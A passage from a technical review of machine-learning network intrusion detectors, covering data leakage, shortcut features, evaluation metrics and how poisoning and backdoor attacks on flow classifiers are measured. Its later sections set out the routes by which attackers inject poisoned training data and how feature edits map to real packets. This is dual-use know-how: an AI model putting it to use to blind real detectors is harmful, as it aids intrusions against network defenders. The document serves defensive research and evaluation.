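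In the second test, each model was trained on all campaigns but one and tested on the one left out. Campos used random forests and XGBoost with several limits on tree depth. The table gives the best binary result for each dataset and the results of two tests in which the training and test flows came from different datasets.

| Binary test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random 70/30 split | Random forest | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.997 |
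| CIC-IDS2017, campaign held out | XGBoost | 80.1% | 47.4% | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaign held out | XGBoost | 98.9% | 91.2% | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, campaign held out | Random forest | 87.0% | 68.6% | 0.767 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | Random forest | 89.7% | 68.3% | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | Random forest | 53.8% | 40.1% | 0.459 |

On the original 2017 data, a detector that had seemed to detect almost every attack missed more than half of the attack flows. Models that also had to classify the type of attack did worse. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the best had a recall of about 25%. On the 2017 data, one multiclass model recognised none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password guessing.

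Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.997 to 0.596. Public datasets rarely identify campaigns, so Campos approximated some campaigns by day and merged similar attacks into broader classes. The denial-of-service attacks in the 2017 data all took place on one day, each with a different tool, so a model tested on a held-out campaign has to recognise a tool it never saw in training. For the second test, Campos also restricted the depth of the trees and discarded part of the benign traffic to balance the classes.

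Errors in the data seem to matter at least as much as the split. On the corrected release, the same kind of holdout gave an F1 of 0.949. This comparison is also imperfect, because the corrected data contains three infiltration campaigns instead of two, and Campos kept only successful attacks. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that detectors fail on every unseen campaign.

When Campos increased the depth of the random forest's trees from 3 to 10 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, precision rose from 87.0% to 98.4% but recall fell from 68.6% to 50.2%. Deeper trees can form tighter boundaries around the campaigns in their training data. With a random split, this would probably raise test scores, since the test flows come from the same campaigns.

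*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* helps separate the effect of time from the effect of an attack being new. It trained on the earliest 70% of each attack family in the corrected 2017 data, tested on the latest 30%, and set the alarm threshold to flag 1% of benign flows.

| Model | Random split | Later flows, known family | Family absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
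| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% |

Recall fell only slightly in tests on later flows, although the false alarm rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. This test does not rule out leakage, because a split by time can fall in the middle of an attack campaign and leave the same tool, target and settings in both the training and test sets. Recall fell much more on attack families absent from the training data, which matches the pattern the paper found on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A random split cannot reveal these larger losses.

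### From one dataset to the other

The two CIC datasets share many attack tools and the same features but come from different laboratory networks, so they provide a fairly easy test of whether a detector works on a new network. Even so, XGBoost models that Campos trained on the 2017 data caught only 23.5% of the attack flows from 2018. Nearly all their alarms were correct (99.6% precision), so they had learned to recognize only a very narrow range of attack patterns. When the models were trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, precision fell to 25.6%.

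The random forest trained on the 2017 data scored an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data, slightly above the 0.767 of the best model trained on the other 2018 campaigns. The settings differed, so the small gap means little, but the two results suggest that training on similar tools from another network can help as much as training on other attacks from the same network.

In the multiclass test, XGBoost trained on 2018 data and tested on 2017 data had an F1 of 0.813 but a balanced accuracy of only 28.6%, because it did well on common classes, mainly benign traffic, and badly on most attack types.

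*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that intrusion detectors repeatedly fail on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. But it also cites Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, who found that using several datasets together can help a model detect more kinds of attack without extra labelling.

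### Datasets that cannot be split properly

*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends splitting by time and testing on a second dataset. Some datasets no longer contain the information needed to split by time or campaign. For example, Campos could not use the NetFlow versions of the common benchmarks because they merge all flows into one file without preserving time boundaries.

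Alemayehu and colleagues checked the order of records in two other public datasets. In CICIoT23, every file they examined behaved like a random sample from one large pool, so even holding out whole files amounts to a random split. In CIC-DDoS2019, 16 of the 17 files contain a block of attacks followed by a block of benign traffic. When the team reserved the last 15% of each file for testing, 15 of the test blocks contained no attacks.

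On both datasets, replacing a random split with blocks of consecutive records changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For CICIoT23, this comparison can't show whether there was leakage, because both splits were effectively random. A more informative test on CIC-DDoS2019 used one day's attacks for training and another day's for testing, and 89% of the test attacks belonged to families absent from the training day. The decision tree missed 3.13% of the test attacks, up from 0.17% with the consecutive blocks. This loss was much smaller than the one Campos found. The team suggests that the new floods resembled the old ones in packet length and timing, so the tree's rules still applied.

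### When the file format reveals the label

A grouped split does not prevent inflated scores if a feature reveals the label in both the training and test sets. Campos suspected this kind of shortcut when his models detected a surprisingly large share of the cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The evidence of cross-site scripting is in the text of a web request, which a flow record does not contain. He suggests that the models had learned quirks of packet timing or size produced by the attack simulation.

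Galal found a much plainer case in Edge-IIoTset. Many of its columns apply only to some packets. For example, a packet that does not use the MQTT protocol has no MQTT topic, so the dataset fills the gap with a zero. The dataset's creators processed normal and attack traffic separately and wrote that zero differently in each. In the MQTT topic column of the small file, 23,055 normal records have "0" and all 133,499 attack records have "0.0".

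The two spellings mean the same thing, but the dataset's instructions are to treat seven such columns as categories. Each distinct text then becomes a separate yes-or-no feature, including "0" and "0.0". In four of the seven columns, the spelling alone separates every attack from every normal record. A decision tree given only one of these columns reached 100% accuracy.

Galal trained six ordinary models according to the instructions, and all scored a macro-F1 of essentially 1. He then merged the spellings, removed duplicates and replaced long text values with general properties such as their length. The best model fell to 0.950, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, fell to 0.700. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, which suits this task poorly, so its earlier near-perfect score was a strong sign that some feature contained the answer.

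The same flaw appears throughout the large file's 2.2 million records. It does not affect studies that leave these columns out or read them as numbers, which makes the two zeros equal. It may partly explain why the neural network in Ferrag and colleagues' baseline tests was so much better at detecting attacks than at identifying their type, since the spelling of the zero reveals that a record is an attack but not which kind.

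Random splits were still unreliable after the file was repaired. Galal rebuilt a dataset from the raw captures and trained a random forest, which had a balanced accuracy of 99.9% under a random split. It did equally well on normal traffic from a soil-moisture, water-level or acidity sensor left out of training. When he held out a device that used Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial machines, balanced accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as random guessing. A neural network scored 81.6%.

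### Addresses and recording times

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested shortcuts and splits on the same data, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, which has 3.6 million flows and seven kinds of attack. One kind is ARP spoofing, in which the attacker tricks other machines into sending their traffic through his own. In the other six, 99.5% of attack flows came from a single address. The dataset's creators also recorded each kind of attack in its own period, so the date alone reveals a great deal about which kind of attack a flow belongs to.

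Roy and Minu trained four models on four sets of features. The smallest set has 55 features that describe a flow's behaviour, such as its packet sizes and timing. They divided the data by capture file, repeated each test with three random splits, and reported the average macro-F1 for attack and benign traffic:

| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
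| All 75, without timestamps | 88.4% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Without host addresses (69) | 88.1% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.3% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 90.6% |

(LightGBM is a gradient-boosting program.)

Removing the host addresses made almost no difference, even though there was only one attacking machine. Removing the ports and protocol details as well raised the scores, which suggests that the models had relied on them in ways that did not carry over to other captures. These differences are uncertain, however, because most averages in the first three rows have a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

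Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall on ARP spoofing from 35.7% to 99.5%, because the model learned when the spoofing took place. Splitting by capture file did not prevent this, since captures of the same attack come from the same period and can end up in both the training and test sets.

Decision trees are well suited to exploiting recording times. Suppose the attacks in a dataset took place on Tuesday and Thursday. A tree can ask whether a flow started after Monday midnight and before Tuesday midnight, and do the same for Thursday. Within each period it can then apply further tests to packet sizes or timing. A linear model instead adds up its features with fixed weights:

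score = w·x + w_t t + b

Here t is the time and w_t is its weight. A positive w_t always makes later flows look more suspicious, and a negative one always makes them look less so. So no single weight can make Tuesday and Thursday look suspicious but Wednesday harmless. The linear model in the experiment gave the timestamps some weight, but its macro-F1 stayed at 90.6%.

The timestamps made the neural network perform worse here, although such a network can in principle represent such periods. Its recall on denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Two near-perfect runs and one with recall of about 18% would produce these figures.

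Roy and Minu also compared the split by capture file with a random split for LightGBM. The random split inflated recall, the share of attacks caught, by 14.0 points when they left out the host addresses and by 5.2 points when they used only behaviour features. But macro-F1 did not rise in either case. With only behaviour features, it fell from 92.6% to 88.7% because precision dropped from 86.8% to 73.4%.

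The behaviour features failed against one attack, DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through what look like ordinary domain-name lookups. The dataset has 1,611 such flows among more than a million benign ones in the same captures. Three of the four models caught 27.8% of the beaconing flows when given all 75 features, but none of the four caught any with the behaviour features alone. Roy and Minu say the models had memorised the attacker's address, but the smaller feature set also lacks ports and protocol details, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. They expect reliable detection to require examining many lookups together, because a single lookup looks normal.

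### How leakage distorts poisoning experiments

A poisoning experiment usually trains one model on clean data and another on corrupted data, then reports how far the score drops. Near-copies of test flows in the training set can make this drop misleadingly small. Suppose every test flow has nine near-copies in the training data, and the model in effect takes a majority vote among them. If an attacker flips 20% of the training labels at random, the vote goes wrong only when at least five of the nine labels are flipped, which happens about 2% of the time. The score therefore barely drops, but a flow from a new campaign would have no near-copies to outvote the flipped labels.

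The same attack can look worse with a different model. A model that labels each flow by its single closest training record will be wrong on 20% of the test flows. The measured damage therefore depends partly on how many copies of the test flows the split leaves in the training data and on how the model uses those copies.

Shortcut features can completely hide the damage from poisoned training data. Suppose somebody follows the Edge-IIoTset instructions and flips 30% of the training labels at random. Among the records with "0.0" in the MQTT topic column, 70% still have the attack label, and a simple decision tree can still classify every test record correctly. Adding noise to the packet features would not lower its accuracy either. The detector would appear very robust, but it relies on zero being written in two different ways, which does not happen in live traffic.

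A detector whose F1 falls only slightly under poisoning, from 0.997 to 0.950, may have been weak on new campaigns even before the poisoning. Campos's results suggest that a similar detector might start at about 0.6 on a new campaign, and an experiment with a random split cannot show how poisoning would change that score. To find out, researchers would need to remove duplicates and shortcut features and hold out whole campaigns before corrupting the training data, and use the same split for the clean and poisoned models.

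## What the reported metrics measure and what they hide

Almost every score in the intrusion detection literature is calculated from the counts in a confusion matrix. The common metrics combine those counts differently, so one detector can score 99% on one metric and 9% on another. Poisoning studies add other metrics, the most important of which, the attack success rate (ASR), has no standard definition.

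### Formulas

For a binary detector, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, with attacks as the positive class.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all flows labelled correctly |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are real attacks |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks caught |
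| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign flows flagged |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | average share correct over the two classes |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | correlation between true and predicted labels |

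Some papers call recall the detection rate or sensitivity. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (2026) reports both the false positive rate and specificity, but specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so the second number adds no information. F1 does not use true negatives. The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that search the records of individual computers for attacks, describes this metric as suitable for highly imbalanced data because it uses all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives).

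With several attack types, each class c in turn plays the role of "attack" and gets its own F1 score and recall. If there are C classes, with n_c flows in class c and N flows in total, then:

macro-F1 = (1/C) Σ_c F1_c

weighted F1 = Σ_c (n_c / N) F1_c

balanced accuracy = (1/C) Σ_c recall_c

Papers sometimes also report weighted recall. Over all classes, it equals Σ_c (n_c / N)(TP_c / n_c) = Σ_c TP_c / N, which is the same as accuracy.

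### Missing three whole classes for 0.02 points

Campos discarded most of the benign traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which left 4,732,958 flows in nine classes. The three web attack classes together have 928 flows. A detector that labels all 928 as benign and gets every other flow right has an accuracy of 4,732,030 / 4,732,958 = 99.98%, so missing three of the eight attack classes lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points. Weighted F1 is 99.97%. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy both fall to 66.7%, because six classes score about 1 and three score 0.

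The unweighted averages help only if the web attacks are separate classes. A binary test groups them with all other attacks in one class of 2.7 million flows, so a detector that misses every web attack loses only 0.03 percentage points of recall and still has a balanced accuracy of 99.98%. A binary study therefore also needs to report recall for each attack type, even though its model doesn't predict the type.

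Weighted averages can also make a model look good when it does badly on most classes. On UNSW-NB15, Campos's multiclass random forest had a weighted recall of 80.5% but a balanced accuracy of 38.2%. He recommends reporting recall for each class, macro averages, and the number of flows or campaigns in each class. The counts matter because small classes make unweighted averages noisy. A 30% test set would contain about 26 of the 87 SQL injection flows, so a single flow would change that class's recall by almost 4 points.

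### Precision depends on how common attacks are

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class, so they do not depend on the mix of attack and benign traffic. Precision does. If a share π of flows are attacks, then with recall R and false positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate on a network where one flow in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million flows, 1,000 are attacks and the detector catches 990. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign flows, which is 9,990 false alarms. Precision is 990 / 10,980, or about 9%. The same detector looks very different on the benchmarks:

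| Traffic | Attack share | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Edge-IIoTset file | 84.6% | 99% | 99.8% | 0.994 | 0.963 |
| Original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables | 16.9% | 99% | 95.3% | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| One attack per 1,000 flows | 0.1% | 99% | 9.0% | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Two attacks per 100,000 flows | 0.002% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.044 |

Balanced accuracy is also 99% in every row. A detector could therefore score an F1 of 0.99 on the small Edge-IIoTset file and still produce almost entirely false alarms in a real factory.

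The attack share in the last row comes from Axelsson's *Base-Rate Fallacy* (2000), the classic statement of the problem. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce its main calculation. Axelsson imagined a site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall from 100% to 70% only lowers that share to 58%, so the share depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would have stopped paying attention by then.

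The calculation depends on what counts as one event. A single flood can produce a million attack flows in an hour, so attacks may be common among flows but rare among incidents. A stealthy intrusion may leave only a few flows. Software can also merge many alarms into one.

Operators also rarely know the attack rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack.

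Another approach is to set a limit on the false positive rate first. Alemayehu and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most attacks in a validation set while flagging at most 1% of benign traffic. This limit does not depend on the mix of classes, but the false positive rate can exceed it on new data. With 20,000 independent benign examples, a threshold that allows 200 false alarms will exceed the 1% limit on future traffic about half the time. Allowing only 176 reduces that chance to 5%.

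### Areas under curves

All the metrics so far are calculated at a single alarm threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and random guessing gives an area equal to the proportion of flows that are attacks.

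Like accuracy in the table above, the ROC area can be high even when precision is low. Suppose that 1% of benign flows score higher than every attack and the other 99% score lower. The ROC area is 0.99, but with one attack per 1,000 flows, no threshold gives a precision above 9.1%, and the area under the precision-recall curve is only about 0.05.

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. If poisoning lowered every score by the same amount, the areas would stay the same, but many attacks would fall below the threshold the operator had already set. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* favors the ROC area for this property when traffic changes, because a metric computed at one threshold reflects both the quality of the model and the choice of threshold. That makes the ROC area useful for comparing models, but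 recall at the existing threshold is more relevant for a detector already in use.

### What poisoning studies report

Studies of label flipping and similar attacks commonly report accuracy, precision, recall and F1. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* uses these four. On clean data from CICIoT2023, a dataset with 33 attack types, its random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 of 74.24%. That F1 is presumably a macro average, in which case the model classified some classes poorly even before any poisoning. Federated studies often track the accuracy of the server's combined model, and backdoor studies usually add the attack success rate (ASR).

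Even when a detector targets a single attack, high accuracy can hide how much of that attack it misses before any poisoning. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) trained two models on unpoisoned data to detect a botnet in CTU-13, a dataset recorded on a university network. Both had an accuracy of 99.9%, but the gradient-boosting model missed 7.5% of the botnet's traffic and the neural network missed 11.3%.

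Four measurements are specific to poisoning. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test data, with no triggers and no corrupted labels. The drop from baseline compares it with a model trained on unpoisoned data:

drop = score of clean-trained model − score of poisoned model

The clean and poisoned models need the same test set, and preferably the same random seed, because a neural network's score varies slightly between training runs. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* followed this procedure with F1 and found an average change below 0.037, which it calls minimal. Whether that is small depends on the baseline. The gradient-boosting model started at 0.959 on CTU-13, so a fall of 0.037 would nearly double its distance from a perfect score.

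The third measurement is recall on the targeted class. An attacker who got all 928 web attack flows in Campos's sample past a detector would lower its accuracy by only 0.02 points, but would reduce its recall on the web attack classes to zero.

### How clean accuracy and ASR can both be near 100%

The fourth measurement, ASR, uses a second set of test inputs. For a backdoor, the researcher takes attack flows from the test set, adds the trigger and counts how many the model now labels benign. Here is an invented example:

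| Test flows | Number | Labelled benign | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no trigger | 10,000 | 9,950 | 50 |
| Attack, no trigger | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| The same attacks with the trigger | 1,000 | 985 | 15 |

Clean accuracy uses the first two rows and is 10,940 / 11,000 = 99.5%. ASR uses only the third row and is 98.5%. Both can be high because they are measured on different inputs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich et al., 2026) reports the same pattern on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a clean accuracy of about 97% and an ASR of 100% for some attacks.

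Some studies use F1 to measure a backdoor's effect instead of attack success rate (ASR). *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.94 for the original model and 0.87 to 0.93 for backdoored ones. Such scores are hard to compare with an ASR because a successful backdoor lowers F1 if triggered inputs keep their true labels but raises it if they carry the attacker's label.

### Which inputs count

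Let t be the label the attacker wants, T(x) the input x with the trigger added, and S a set of test inputs. Then:

ASR = (number of x in S for which f(T(x)) = t) / (number of x in S)

Spelter and colleagues restrict S to inputs whose true label is not t, as do *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and a paper on image classifiers, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). The restriction is essential in intrusion detection, where t is usually "benign" and most traffic is benign. About 83% of the flows in the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables are benign. If S contained every flow in those tables, a perfect detector with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 83%, as long as the trigger did not change its predictions.

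*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* further narrows S to inputs that a clean model classifies correctly. Without this restriction, an attack that the detector would have missed anyway would count as a success for the poisoner. The study added its trigger to 200 test points in each of its two botnet datasets. If those test points are independent, an ASR of 95% in a single run has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

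Studies can also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) describe their goal as making the model misclassify traffic that contains the trigger. A binary detector that misclassifies an attack always labels it benign. For a multiclass detector, an attack success rate (ASR) that counted every misclassification would include a flood labelled as botnet traffic, which still raises an alarm.

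Chathoth and Lee also insert their trigger as extra packets, because a real attacker usually cannot edit the features that the detector computes from traffic. Spelter and colleagues edit the features directly. Their method is simpler, but some edited records may not correspond to any traffic that an attacker could send. The same attack success rate is stronger evidence of a practical threat when the trigger is inserted as packets.

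### What the trigger does to a clean model

A trigger changes the input, and that change alone may fool an unpoisoned model. For example, if the trigger makes a flow much slower, a clean detector may label the flow benign because it no longer resembles a flood. This is an evasion attack, since it works without poisoned training data.

Spelter and colleagues searched for backdoors by changing one feature at a time. In one model, they had poisoned only the rate of packets sent back by the server, but small changes to any of four unpoisoned timing features also caused the model to label at least 80% of attack flows benign. When they ranked the features by the size of the change needed, the poisoned one came 21st. They therefore trained a comparison model on a small amount of trusted data and looked for features that affected the two models differently.

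Every ASR should likewise be reported with a clean-trained model's result on the same triggered attacks. If a clean-trained model labels 300 of the 1,000 triggered attacks in the example as benign, poisoning has raised the share that gets through from 30% to 98.5%, a gain of 68.5 percentage points. Showing both rates is better than giving only the difference, since a 68.5-point gain could also mean a rise from 0 to 68.5%, which is a much less reliable backdoor for the attacker.

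*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical and other images, measures attack success rate on held-out inputs from outside the target class and reports clean accuracy beside it. It runs each test five times, including a control with no poisoned data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) tests the wrong trigger as a further check. The wrong trigger should never work, and if it does, the model may be reacting to anything unusual rather than to the attacker's pattern.

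### One study with two kinds of ASR

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, trained binary detectors on CIC and UNSW data and poisoned one client. They compared label flipping with feature poisoning, which alters the values of the most influential feature. They concluded that label flipping fails because the server's accuracy visibly collapses, while feature poisoning succeeds because accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both stay high. Some of their results on the CIC data are below. The 3% feature-poisoning result comes only from the text of the study's 2024 preprint.

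| Attack | Share of the client's data poisoned | Server accuracy | ASR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1% | 0.043 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| Label flipping | 3% | 0.968 | 0.033 | 1.001 |
| Label flipping | 10% | 0.032 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Feature poisoning | 1% | 0.964 | 0.963 | 1.927 |
| Feature poisoning | 3% | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.107 |
| Feature poisoning | 20% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 1.519 |

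For label flipping, the team computed the attack success rate (ASR) by flipping every label in the test set and measuring accuracy again. With two classes, a prediction matches the flipped label exactly when it is wrong about the true one, so ASR = 1 − accuracy. In all twenty label-flipping runs, the two sum to between 0.997 and 1.004. ASR therefore adds no information, and the two cannot both be high. The preprint counts an attack as successful if both are at least 0.40, which label flipping can achieve only if accuracy is between 0.40 and 0.60, and no run met that condition. A sudden collapse would be easy to notice from accuracy alone.

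For feature poisoning, the team instead changed the test inputs. They gave each benign record the influential feature's average value among attacks, and gave each attack the average among benign records. The description of this step does not mention flipping labels, so the most natural reading is that ASR is accuracy on the altered test set. An ASR of 0.963 would then mean that the model still classified 96.3% of the records correctly, so altering the feature had little effect. This would also explain why ASR is low whenever accuracy is low.

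ASR could also mean the share of altered records that the model gets wrong. The numbers would then fit only if changing one feature reversed almost every prediction. This reading suits the study's defence experiments better, since there the ASR on the CIC data falls to between 0.01 and 0.34 while accuracy stays above 0.90. But on either reading the result is weak evidence about the effect of poisoning, because the study gives no ASR for the unpoisoned model, which might respond to the altered feature in the same way.

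The large swings in accuracy may come more from poorly trained models than from the poison. The unpoisoned model scored 0.9680, and so did the models with 3% label flipping and 25% feature poisoning. The model with 10% label flipping scored 0.0320, which is exactly 1 − 0.9680. This pattern would appear if 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class and each model gave every record the same label. The clients' average loss without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 (ln 2) of a model that assigns each class a probability of one half.

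It is also unclear how much data the attacker controlled. The preprint describes two clients and the published version describes ten, but both report the same server scores to four decimal places. If clients hold equal amounts of data, 1% of one client's records is 0.5% of all training data with two clients and 0.1% with ten.

### The numbers needed to judge a poisoning result

For a backdoor in a binary detector, six percentages are enough to judge the main claim. They are shown here with the figures from the invented example, assuming that the clean-trained model did equally well on ordinary traffic:

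| Measured on the same test flows | Clean-trained model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flows flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Targeted attacks caught, no trigger | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Targeted attacks labelled benign, with trigger | 30.0% | 98.5% |

Each row also needs the number of flows tested and how much the results varied across repeated training runs. The study should state how many training records the attacker changed and what share of the training data they made up. If the poisoning targets one attack type, recall on the other types shows whether it affected them too. With these figures and an assumed attack rate, readers can work out precision for their own network.

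A label-flipping study needs only the first two rows because label flipping involves no trigger. For a multiclass detector, the second row should be split into one row per attack type, and the study should report separately how often the model mistakes one attack type for another and how often it labels an attack as benign.

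## How an attacker can get data into the training set

To poison a detector, an attacker must add records to its training data or change existing ones. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, call these abilities "append" and "write" permission. Anyone who can send packets to a monitored network may have append permission. Write permission requires access to the stored data, and only it lets an attacker relabel other people's traffic.

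There are five main routes. The shares in the last column are rough estimates, not measurements from working detectors.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Control of features | Control of labels | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sent to a monitored network | a way to send packets, or an infected machine inside | own traffic only | none | about 0.1 to 1% of records |
| Labels assigned by another tool | the same, plus some idea of how the tool works | own traffic only | indirect | about 0.1 to 1% of records |
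| Shared or downloaded dataset | a contribution that the collector accepts, or a copy that others download | full | none for most contributions, full for a copy | small for a contribution, up to 100% for a copy |
| Insider | access to the stored training data | full | full | any, but large changes are easier to notice |
| Compromised federated client | control of one or more participants | full, for those clients | full, for those clients | up to 0.1% of clients among many devices; 1 to 50% if one organisation in a small group is compromised |

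### Traffic that ends up in the training data

An operator who retrains a detector on recorded network traffic also trains it on whatever outsiders sent. The original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables have about 16.2 million flows. An attacker would have to add about 16,000 flows to make up 0.1% of a collection that size, or about 164,000 to make up 1%. An automated tool can send that many quickly. A share of 40% would take 10.8 million flows, two-thirds as many as the network itself produced, and somebody would probably notice.

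*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* assumes an attacker who can add connections but cannot change or remove anyone else's, and cannot control the labels. Each training record in that study summarises 30 seconds of one internal machine's connections, so the attacker's extra connections can end up in a record that otherwise describes legitimate activity and keeps its "benign" label. Poisoning 0.1 to 1% of the records was often enough to plant a backdoor, whereas earlier studies had used 2 to 20%.

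Anomaly detectors don't need labels, because they treat all their training traffic as normal. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trains its detector only on benign traffic. The experimenters run the attacks themselves, so they can log when each attack phase starts and ends and leave those periods out of the training data. An operator has no such log for a real intruder who is already on the network when recording begins, so the detector can learn the intruder's traffic as normal.

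### Labels that another tool assigns

Labelling traffic by hand is slow, so an operator may use a signature-based detector or an older model instead. An attacker who can predict how that tool will label traffic then has some influence over the labels as well as the features.

The 2011 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, describes an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Autograph first looked for machines that were scanning the network, then derived blocking rules from their other traffic. An attacker could use a machine under their control to scan the network, so that it looked infected, and then send packets resembling legitimate requests. Autograph would then create a rule that blocked real users.

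Some recent detectors label their own training data. *Enhancing Autonomous Online Intrusion Detection for IoT with Balanced Learning* (2026) uses pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as correct. If such a model confidently classifies an attack as benign, it may then train on that attack as an example of benign traffic. An attacker could therefore get mislabeled data into the training set by evading the current version of the detector, without altering any labels directly.

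### Datasets, insiders and federated clients

Attackers usually cannot edit an existing training database, but Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that they can supply new examples through public repositories and honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to contact, so its owner can treat everything it receives as hostile. Ordinary-looking traffic sent there may be labeled as an attack and cause false alarms later. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a popular benchmark has far more power, because they control every feature and label in the file. Users would find the changes if they compared the copy with the original.

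An insider with access to the training data can do the same to an organisation's private records. Huang and colleagues note that outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, while insiders could also alter benign ones. Their paper leaves this insider threat to future work.

A federated client controls its own features and labels. An attacker who has fully taken over the client's software can also carry out model poisoning. This is much stronger because the weights don't have to come from training on any data, but it requires deeper access to the machine.

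### From a row in a table to packets on a network

Many poisoning experiments change numbers in a table. An attacker who has only append permission must instead send packets from which the flow tool will compute those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the rows, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a row x = φ(z). Most security applications have no simple way to reverse φ. Many objects may share one row, and some rows correspond to no object.

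Editing the values in a traffic record can produce a row that no real traffic could. In the refused FTP login from the first section, the visitor sends five packets with 25 bytes of content in total, and the longest has 13 bytes. If someone changes the average forward packet length in a spreadsheet from 5 to 50 bytes and leaves the other columns alone, the row contradicts itself. Five packets averaging 50 bytes would contain 250 bytes, not 25, and the average would exceed the 13-byte maximum.

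To reach an average of 50 with five packets, the visitor would have to send another 225 bytes, perhaps in a very long password. That would also raise the total and maximum, and the visitor would no longer be trying the password "123456". Extra commands would leave the guess intact, but they would add packets in both directions and make the exchange longer. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, which may help or spoil the attack.

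Pierazzi and colleagues recommend that every problem-space attack state four kinds of constraint, which carry over to network traffic as follows:

- The changes must be available to the attacker. Someone who can only add connections can raise a count or a total but never lower it.
- The traffic must still do its job. A password guess has to reach the server, and a flood has to burden it.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
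- It must survive cleaning. *Closing the Loop*, for example, removes packets that arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other and match in address, protocol, port and size, so rapid identical packets would mostly disappear.

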